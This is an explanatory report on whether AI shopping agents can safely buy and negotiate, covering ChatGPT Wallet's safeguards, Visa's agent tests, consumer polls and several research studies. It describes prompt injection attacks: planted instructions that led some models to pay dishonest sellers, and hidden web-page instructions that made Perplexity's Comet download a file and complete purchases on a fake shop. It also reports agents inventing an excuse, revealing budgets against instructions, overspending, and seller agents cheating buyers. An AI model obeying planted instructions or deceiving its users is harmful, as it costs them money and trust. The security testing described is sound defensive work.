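# Can consumers safely let AI agents shop and negotiate for them?

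## How ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay, and what it protects

An AI shopping agent is software that uses a language model to search for, compare, negotiate over or buy goods for a person. Companies in the field call this agentic commerce. Someone might ask an agent for a television under $800 that works with a child's games console. The agent asks about anything the person left out, searches shops, compares prices and return policies, and proposes a model. If it has permission to buy, it fills in the shop's checkout form and pays. The counterparty, meaning whoever is on the other side of the deal, could be a seller, a seller's agent or a scammer, and any of them may gain by misleading the agent.

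How much can go wrong depends on how much the person delegates to the agent. At the lowest level of delegation, the agent gives advice and the person buys. At the next level, the agent prepares a purchase and the person approves it. Above that, the person sets limits in advance, such as $50 a week for groceries, and the agent buys within them without asking. At the highest level, the agent negotiates and buys as it sees fit.

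"Safe" can mean four things here:

- The payment is secure: nobody steals the card details or charges more than the person agreed to.
- The choice is good: the product suits the person's needs.
- The price is fair, given what else was on offer.
- There is a remedy afterwards if something goes wrong.

An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it can pay securely but buy the wrong television at too high a price.

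### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet, step by step

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI calls it the first wallet that both hides the real card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). US ChatGPT Pro subscribers can use it if they are 18 or older and hold an eligible US-issued card. It works through dots, which Reuters describes as OpenAI's always-on AI agents (*OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026).

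ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second try at payments. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon backed away from it, and by March 2026 had replaced it with a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. When the agent has something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card to be charged, then approves the order with Face ID, a fingerprint scan or a similar check. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

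The card network issues a payment token only after the approval. This token is a substitute card number that lets the agent pay without seeing the real one. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the token has its own security code and expiry date, and that the charge goes to the real card. Because the token looks like any other card, shops can accept it through their existing checkouts.

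The token protects the card number from theft. A shop's database can leak card numbers, and so can an agent, for instance if it mistakes text planted in a page or message for an instruction (prompt injection). With the wallet, neither the shop nor the agent has the real number. A stolen token could still be worth something to a thief, and how much depends on where it works, its spending limit and how long it lasts.

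The review and the security check protect against purchases the user never wanted, but they rely on what the user can see. Someone looking at one television and its price cannot tell which better models the agent passed over, or whether another shop sells the same set for $60 less. A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the user read the screen, and someone who approves ten small orders a day may well stop reading them.

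The record can serve as evidence in a later dispute. If the agent orders two televisions when the user approved one, the record supports the user. It supports the shop if the user approved the wrong television and regrets it.

Users also keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives the example of a defective item. If a television works but cannot do what the buyer needed, it is not defective, and the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy. The law on who pays for an agent's mistakes remains unsettled.

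At launch, the user approves every order, but OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate whole purchases by setting a spending limit, a category of goods or a time period, with a biometric check when they set the limits. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes the wallet as if it already worked that way. Under preset limits, the token and the dispute rights would remain, but the user would no longer see the goods before paying, which is the wallet's only check on whether the agent chose well.

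Constantin, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. If OpenAI later charged shops a commission, it would have a reason to steer users towards the shops that pay.

Many purchases may fail because shops have spent years building defences against automated buyers. OpenAI warns that some websites may block its agents by accident and that fraud systems may decline legitimate orders. It has published a playbook that asks sites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. It is also working with the fraud-prevention firms Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd. Other businesses block agents on purpose. United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Amazon keeps them from buying on its platform.

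### What other companies offer as proof of safety

The central idea of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is the signed mandate. A mandate states what the user has authorised, and its digital signature lets others check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If they will be away, they sign an intent mandate, which sets conditions in advance, such as a television of a certain size for under $800 by Friday.

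The cart mandate serves much the same purpose as the approval record in ChatGPT Wallet. The intent mandate supports a level of delegation that OpenAI has so far only planned. It can prove that the agent stayed under $800, but not that the television was worth $800 or that the user would have picked it.

Visa has concentrated on helping shops tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot. It developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, with support from partners including Microsoft, Shopify and Adyen, according to Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025). Consumers benefit mainly indirectly, because a shop that recognises their agent is less likely to turn it away. The protocol does not verify to the agent that the shop is genuine, so a convincing fake shop remains a danger. By late 2025 Visa and its partners had completed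 hundreds of controlled purchases by agents, and in one pilot an agent from Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, demonstrated a purchase of Bose headphones.

Sherri Haymond, a Mastercard executive, said at the wallet's launch that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust built into payments. Mastercard's own programme, Agent Pay, registers agents before they can transact and gives them tokens to pay with. Stripe, a payment processor that worked with OpenAI on Instant Checkout, also introduced a token. Users can restrict it to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time, which reduces what a thief could do with it.

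PayPal focuses more on what happens after the sale. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* reports that PayPal's agreement with OpenAI, due to take effect in 2026, included buyer and seller protections, parcel tracking and dispute resolution. PayPal also offers checkout inside chats with Perplexity, an AI search company.

Amazon and Perplexity also run shopping agents, and both have stressed how they handle personal data. Amazon has said Buy for Me, its feature for ordering from other companies' websites, encrypts the customer's name, address and payment details. Perplexity has said Comet, its browser with a built-in agent, keeps login details on the user's device and off the company's servers.

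| Safeguard | Companies that stress it | Risk it addresses | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token | OpenAI, Mastercard, Stripe | Theft of the real card number | A real payment to a dishonest shop |
| Approval of each purchase | OpenAI | Orders the user never wanted | Better offers the user never saw |
| Signed mandate | Google | Disputes over what the user authorised | A poor choice within the authorised terms |
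| Identification of agents | Visa, Mastercard | Hostile bots posing as customers' agents | Fake shops; genuine agents that choose badly |
| Encryption or local storage | Amazon, Perplexity | Theft of personal data | Misuse of an agent that is already logged in |
| Buyer protection | PayPal, card networks | Faulty goods | Goods that work but do not suit the buyer |

Most items in the table concern the payment and its paperwork. None of them makes an agent better at finding a low price, and the user's approval is the only point at which someone can catch a bad choice.

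### How well agents choose: Visa's test

Visa has also tested how well agents choose, and published the results on 5 November, eight days before OpenAI launched the wallet (Visa, 2026). It gave 22 AI models from 12 developers 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model tried each scenario three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in all, though the press reported only 15 shopping trips per agent.

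Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, explains that the shopper was also an AI agent. Visa gave it a list of requirements, and it volunteered only some of them, much as a real customer would. In one scenario, the shopper wanted a television, mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended, and said it had a membership with a third-party supplier. The other agent had to ask about the budget, the video formats the television had to support, and the gaming requirements.

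The models passed 57.2% of runs. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement Visa had set and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing. A model that bought the right television by luck failed, so the pass rate is not the share of purchases that suited the shopper, although Wahba's account comes close to reading it that way.

More worrying for consumers, 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, which is about 230 of the 990 runs, or 23%. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper anyway, so at most 23% of runs went wrong in this way. An approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet would help shoppers catch some of these purchases, but fewer where the shopper had also forgotten about the games console.

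Repeating a scenario often changed the result. Models passed 57.2% of single attempts, but they passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That figure would have been about 19% if the attempts were independent and 57% if the models were perfectly consistent, so one good purchase is only modest evidence that the next will be good.

The two best models, one from Google and one from Meta, each passed 82.2% of runs, and the worst passed 28.9%. A Claude model came third with 76%, and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64%, though that may not be the model that runs dots. Asking questions seems to have mattered a good deal. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged 70.2%, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The five most expensive models to run passed 67.1% of runs, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

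Visa's launch in Taiwan a week later came with slightly different figures, including an overall pass rate of 56.6% (蘇, 2026, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*). The difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

More importantly, the test covered the choice of product but not the payment, which Visa plans to add, and Visa describes no sellers who tried to mislead the agents. The failures therefore came from ordinary misunderstanding, and a market with scammers could well produce more. Visa has some interest in showing that trust is a problem, because it sells services meant to make agentic commerce trustworthy. But it has at least as strong an interest in people using agents, and its head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told Roberts, "We're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective."

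### What the polls show

Consumers seem to agree with him. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. The two figures appear to come from different polls.

The 23% is from the Visa Trust Index, which Visa (2026) released on 9 September. The Harris Poll questioned 2,065 US consumers for Visa on 26–28 May 2026, more than five months before ChatGPT Wallet existed. Visa reports that 23% "trust GenAI to handle payment transactions on their behalf" but does not print the question. The 54% probably comes from a Morning Consult poll, also for Visa, that Wahba dates to October 2026. A year earlier, Visa put the share of US shoppers using AI for at least one shopping task at 47%, based on a Morning Consult poll of 14–16 October 2025.

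Visa also reports in the Trust Index that 61% of respondents would trust Visa to handle transactions by agents, but this figure deserves more suspicion than the 23%. The 23% is about a technology in general, while the 61% is about a familiar company that already processes people's payments, so the gap does not show that Visa's involvement makes an agent safer. A card network can secure the payment, but it does not control which television the agent picks.

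In another Visa survey, 58% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent comparing prices and 38% with one completing a purchase, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*. Only 27% were comfortable with an agent spending money on its own without limits, and six in ten would not let it spend any amount without approval. By those figures, ChatGPT Wallet, which requires approval for every purchase, launched at about the level of delegation most people will tolerate, and OpenAI's plan for preset limits goes beyond it.

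Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to surveys in the United States, Australia and New Zealand also want to see how an agent reaches its decisions. An approval screen that lists the items and the total does not show them how the agent chose those items.

Visa commissioned or ran all these surveys, which is a reason to check them against what people do. A Bain consultancy analysis cited by Wahba found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Traffic from AI tools to US retail sites rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though from a small base, according to the research firm Emarketer. In late 2025, Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. By September 2026, its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was more cautious,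 saying in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) that people had taken up AI for shopping but not yet for paying.

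## What Magentic Marketplace showed about steering an agent's choice

Visa's shopping test apparently had no dishonest sellers. A year earlier, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University had built a simulated market that included them. Magentic Marketplace, which they described in October 2025, has AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. The businesses and payments are fake, so the researchers could try frauds that would have cost real customers money.

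### How the simulated market works

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran the market with either 33 buyers and 99 businesses or 100 buyers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some experiments and contractors in others. Each buyer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities.

One sample buyer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory of names and descriptions, then messages restaurants to ask about details missing from their listings. The restaurants' agents reply and send proposals with items and prices, and her agent pays for one of them. Her agent has instructions to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, and it has the average price of each item.

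The researchers score each purchase by its utility to the buyer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $10.99 on average, their value to the buyer is $21.98. Paying $9.99 at a restaurant with both amenities gives her a utility of $11.99. Paying $9.99 at one without live music gives her −$9.99, because fit is 0 and the meal counts for nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all buyers.

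That is harsher than real life, since most people would get something out of dinner without a band. It also makes finding the right business matter far more than haggling. Talking the price down by $1 gains the buyer $1, while overlooking an amenity loses her $21.98. The agents could negotiate by message, but Bansal and colleagues report no results on discounts or on which side bargained better. Their experiments are evidence about how sellers can steer an agent's choice, but not about whether sellers can outbargain it.

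### Why more search results made things worse

In the easiest version of the market, each buyer's agent received the three best-matching businesses and only had to ask questions and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the research, instead names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two Claude models, so the order among the top models isn't very reliable.

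Welfare fell when agents had to write their own queries and page through the results. The leading models still did better than buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, but no better than picking at random from the businesses that met every requirement, a list no real shopper would have.

The researchers then varied the consideration set, meaning the businesses an agent is shown and can choose among. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The best possible total welfare for the market of 100 buyers was about $2,200, by Microsoft's rounded figures.

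| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |

For Sonnet 4, that is a drop from about $18 to $6 per buyer. (Microsoft's text gives GPT-5's final total as $1,400, but its chart and the 44% both imply about $1,100.) GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which means it did little thinking before acting, so it might lose less at its normal settings.

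Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, but that term usually describes people faced with too many good options, and most of the extra results here were probably poor matches. The researchers generated a few candidate businesses around each buyer's order, an average of three (300 businesses for 100 buyers), and made sure that an offer tailored to one buyer would not satisfy another. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what its buyer wanted.

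Most models messaged only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 messages per buyer when it had 100 results, but its buyers' welfare still fell by about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text an agent works from and make the first offers it receives more likely to be poor.

A shopping platform could do similar damage just by padding its search results, without making any false statements. A good filter could also help more than a longer list.

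### Which tricks worked on the agents

In another set of experiments, the researchers gave some businesses descriptions containing fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The weaker injection posed as an instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one added a made-up emergency involving the business's competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although under the stronger prompt injection Gemini's average payments to honest restaurants fell to 1.6 out of a possible 3. GPT-4o and two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4b, did much worse, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented reviews,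 tricks that also work on people. No humans took part in the experiments, so we can't tell from them whether the agents were more gullible than human shoppers.

The good results deserve some caution because each result probably rests on about 15 purchases, with at most three payments per run and five runs per experiment. That is enough to show that GPT-4o failed badly under prompt injection. But a model that fell for a trick one time in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of making 15 purchases without a mistake, and a scammer can try far more than 15 times.

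### First-proposal bias

First-proposal bias is an agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives without comparing later ones. Every model that could reliably make purchases showed this bias. These models accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it 86.7% of the time.

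Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. The ratios are also imprecise. The published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which again suggests 15 purchases per result. If so, a rate of 6.7% is a single purchase, and one more would halve the ratio.

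The share of first offers accepted is a more reliable figure. An agent choosing at random would match GPT-4.1's nine out of 15 only about 3% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5's 14 out of 15 almost never. Bansal's later talk, also called *Magentic Marketplace*, gives the range as almost 80 to 100%, which leaves out GPT-4.1's 60%.

It is less clear that the bias left buyers worse off. The three competing businesses were identical in a separate test of whether position in the search results mattered, but Bansal and colleagues do not say whether the proposals in the first-offer test differed. If they did, some buyers may have overpaid by taking the first, though the researchers report no loss of welfare from this test. The test clearly shows that the agents did not wait for other offers, which sellers in a real market could exploit by answering quickly and charging more.

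The newest of these models date from 2025, and Bansal's talk reports no rerun on later ones. More recent experiments have examined a related habit, anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later ones towards it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that anchoring persisted in negotiations between frontier models. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer also influenced agents on the other side of the market, who had no need to match it. An agent can be anchored and still compare offers, so neither result shows whether newer models would wait for a second proposal.

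Training may help. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent was selling to three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent went straight to the highest bidder, who had a budget of $25.40, and never approached another buyer who had $40.11 to spend. After training, the agent offered all three its list price of $34.99 before choosing one. Although this agent was selling rather than shopping, its mistake before training was much the same.

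### How agents choose from a page of products

Even when an agent sees all the products at once, as on an ordinary shop page, their position can sway its choice. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied where products appeared and which labels they carried. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17%.

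This seems to conflict with Magentic Marketplace, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among identical businesses wherever they appeared in the search results. The different tasks may explain some of the conflict. But Allouah and colleagues collected nearly 4,000 choices per model, compared with what looks like 15 in Microsoft's test, so I don't find the even split very reassuring.

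Labels also affected agents' choices. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised that to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. A real platform's pick may well be a good product, but the platform decides which products get the label and may have its own reasons for choosing them.

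Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI reword one product's description without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

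Users have some control over an agent's choice through what they ask for. Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. When they were also told to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick label, though some position bias remained.

Newer models have their own tastes. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks based on real New York hotels, and showed each task in two orders. Five small models took the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves, and Kireyev used their choices to estimate what an extra point of review score, out of ten, was worth to each model:

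willingness to pay = (weight on review score ÷ weight on price) × $250

The weights come from a statistical model of the choices that measures price on a logarithmic scale. A typical nightly rate is $250. The result was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini averaged $393.

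The more expensive rooms may have been worth it to some travellers. But a traveller who gives only a budget and a neighbourhood gets the model's preferences for everything else, and can't easily find out what they are. Eleven of the 23 models also favoured all five major hotel chains over comparable independent hotels, although the number fell to seven once Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood.

### Scams against a real browser agent

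In 2025, security researchers at Guardio tried similar deceptions on Perplexity's Comet, a browser that people use. *Scamlexity* describes three of their tests. In the first, they used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user.

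Guardio, which sells protection against scams, does not report how often each outcome occurred, so its test shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Guardio also started Comet on the fake site, as if an advert or a spam email had already fooled the user, which is a realistic way to get there. *We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card* (2026), from another security firm, Malwarebytes, shows that such shops also exist outside tests.

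In the second test, Comet opened a link in a fake bank email, took the user to a real phishing page and encouraged them to enter their login details. The third test used prompt injection. Guardio hid instructions in a web page behind what looked like a check for human visitors, and Comet followed them and clicked a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could use a harmful one.

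Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* describes research by Brave, a rival browser company, in which an attacker could put the hidden instructions in a comment on someone else's site. On a shopping site, an attacker might use a product review the same way, even if the seller is honest.

Perplexity had reason to know about this kind of weakness before it released Comet, because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits points to a blog post and a research paper in which Perplexity explains how it addressed the findings. Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of Guardio's and Brave's work in a letter demanding that Perplexity keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's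 store.

By November 2025, Perplexity had changed Comet so that users could watch what the agent was doing and had to give explicit permission before it logged in or completed a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. It is unclear whether Guardio's tests prompted the change. The new controls should stop the silent purchase of the Apple Watch, provided the agent reliably asks and the user notices that the shop is fake. They would do less about the bank email, because there the user would have typed in their own password, on a page that their agent had opened and treated as genuine.

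## What Project Deal showed about agents bargaining for people

Magentic Marketplace left open how well agents bargain. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with real people and their belongings. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees took part in a week-long agent-to-agent market, where AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. This was the highest level of delegation, because nobody approved a purchase or corrected an agent once trading began. Anthropic says it would not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

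### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent. It also gave each person a $100 budget, which they later received as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the workplace messaging service.

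Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about the two models, and which market was real, only after completing a survey.

The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Counting both buyers and sellers, that is about 5.4 deals per person. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. But no group of employees traded for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the agents did better than employees would have done with an office noticeboard.

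The agents also made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed its slow reply on a house move it had made up. An approval screen would have let the first owner catch the duplicate snowboard, but the second would have had to read the agent's messages to catch the invented move.

### What the stronger model was worth

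| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was $20.05, so Opus was worth about 13% to sellers and 12% to buyers. The sellers' gain of $2.68 is 22% of the median price, $12, but an average gain is better compared with an average price. Although the estimates compare sales of the same item, the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the figures overstate how well it bargained.

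Much of the advantage comes at someone else's expense. If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the effects nearly cancel out and the price rises by 23 cents. People might therefore pay for better agents just to avoid falling behind.

In one extreme case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the seller and for $65 when an Opus agent did. The $27 gap is about ten times the average effect. In the $65 deal, the buyer's agent, also Opus, opened by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Revealing the budget probably weakened the buyer's position.

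Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had initially asked for about $26 more. After allowing for that, the gain shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions affected their agents' results.

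### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so deals that favoured buyers and deals that favoured sellers could have cancelled out in the averages.

The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but a sample of 28 is too small to tell, because a 17–11 split is consistent with anything from a mild preference for Haiku's results to a strong preference for Opus's.

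The worry is still reasonable. The participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, but a real shopper sees only one and is unlikely to notice a missing $2.45.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. Strangers might treat each other worse. All the agents were Claude models, and nobody tried prompt injection or pretended to be an honest seller. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its stronger model is worth having.

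### Agents that overspend or reveal the budget

An earlier experiment with several companies' models suggests the same thing. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and houses, although nothing was actually sold. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

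Buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more when the seller's agent was strong, and sellers with weaker agents received 7–14% less when the buyer's agent was strong. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses must dominate these percentages, which makes them hard to compare with the 12–13% in Project Deal. But in both experiments, the side with the weaker agent got worse prices.

Some agents also broke their budgets. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest overspending rate, at 11.8%, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.3%. The other seven models were below 5%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the problem would fall on the people least able to afford it. A payment token with a maximum amount would block such purchases even if the agent had agreed to them.

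A spending cap protects a buyer less when it is above the retail price. When the budget was 20% above retail, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than retail. Often the buyer's agent had revealed its budget, despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent had raised its price to match. Agents with bigger budgets also got smaller discounts, by up to nine percentage points. Part of that difference may arise because a buyer with a small budget can only complete a deal at a large discount. Even so, people can tell the agent a lower budget than the limit they set on the payment.

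Keeping the budget secret may not be enough. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) sent agents to shop for headphones. Some agents had a confidential budget, while others had only a description of the customer, for example as a consultant who travels a lot. Another AI then read each conversation with the seller's agent and guessed the most that the customer would pay.

For every extra $100 the customer was assumed to be willing to pay, the guess rose by about $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a confidential budget. Removing details such as the customer's job from the conversation made little difference, because the agent's questions still indicated what the customer would pay. However, Alavi and Nozari invented both the customers and what they would pay, so the guesses may partly reflect shared stereotypes about consultants and students. They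 also measured only what a seller could infer, not whether sellers would charge more.

### Sellers who know more than the buyer

Some buyers can't judge a purchase even after making it. A driver who pays for a major repair often can't tell whether a minor one would have been enough. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market over 16 rounds, with four GPT-5.1 agents selling and four buying.

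In each round, a buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving it is worth $10. The small repair costs the seller $2 and solves only small problems, while the big repair costs $6 and solves either kind. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps $1.60.

The most profitable fraud is to do the small repair every time and charge for the big one. It solves the problem half the time, so the buyer can expect:

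expected gain = ½ × $10 − price = $5 − price

A buyer who expects this fraud should therefore refuse to pay more than $3.40. The table shows what happened when buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before but could not check which repair they had received. The last row comes from a 2011 laboratory experiment with people.

| Goal given to the sellers' agents | Big problems given only the small repair | Buyer's earnings per round | Seller's earnings per round |
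|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | $2.87 | $2.17 |
| Their own profit | 100% | $0.87 | $1.57 |
| Fairness between seller and buyer | 5% | $4.42 | $0.93 |
| The highest combined earnings | 3% | $6.42 | −$1.06 |
| Human buyers and sellers | 64% | $0.94 | $2.65 |

Buyers earned more than sellers in 14 of the 16 versions of the repeated market, but in some of those versions the total gain was so small that even the larger share was worth little. Buyers earned at least $4 a round in every version where the sellers' agents had one of the two generous goals, and less than $3 in all the others.

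Low prices protected buyers more than their agents' judgement did. When sellers pursued their own profit, buyers in the version shown in the table paid $4.11 on average, which left an expected gain of $0.89. They bought 78% of the time, although they could have kept $1.60 by staying out. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers' agents based their decisions on the price and did not account for the seller's incentive to cheat.

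A shopper can't choose the goal of the seller's agent, and most businesses will presumably tell theirs to seek profit. Leaving the goal blank didn't make the agents honest either. A liability rule that required sellers to solve the problem worked better. Every buyer took part in single-round markets with this rule, although profit-seeking sellers still overcharged.

With ordinary goods, the buyer at least discovers the quality on delivery. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality, which cost the buyer $4. Nobody told the sellers to cheat. When only ratings discouraged cheating, about 46 of 357 sales per run were counterfeit (13%). When sellers could back a listing with an $8 deposit, which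 a cheated buyer could claim for a $1 fee, the number fell to 14 of 462 (3%).

The deposit works only if buyers claim it. If a share *q* of cheated buyers do so, the seller's average profit from cheating is:

profit from cheating = $6 − $8 × *q*

This is less than the honest $4 only if more than a quarter of cheated buyers make a claim. A buyer's agent that pays and never checks the goods would weaken the protection for everyone.

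The size of the improvement is uncertain because Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times. In a further test, sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure. Ratings alone limited counterfeits to 7 to 10 per run. Deposits cut that to one or none under two kinds of pressure but made little difference in a price war.

### What economists expect

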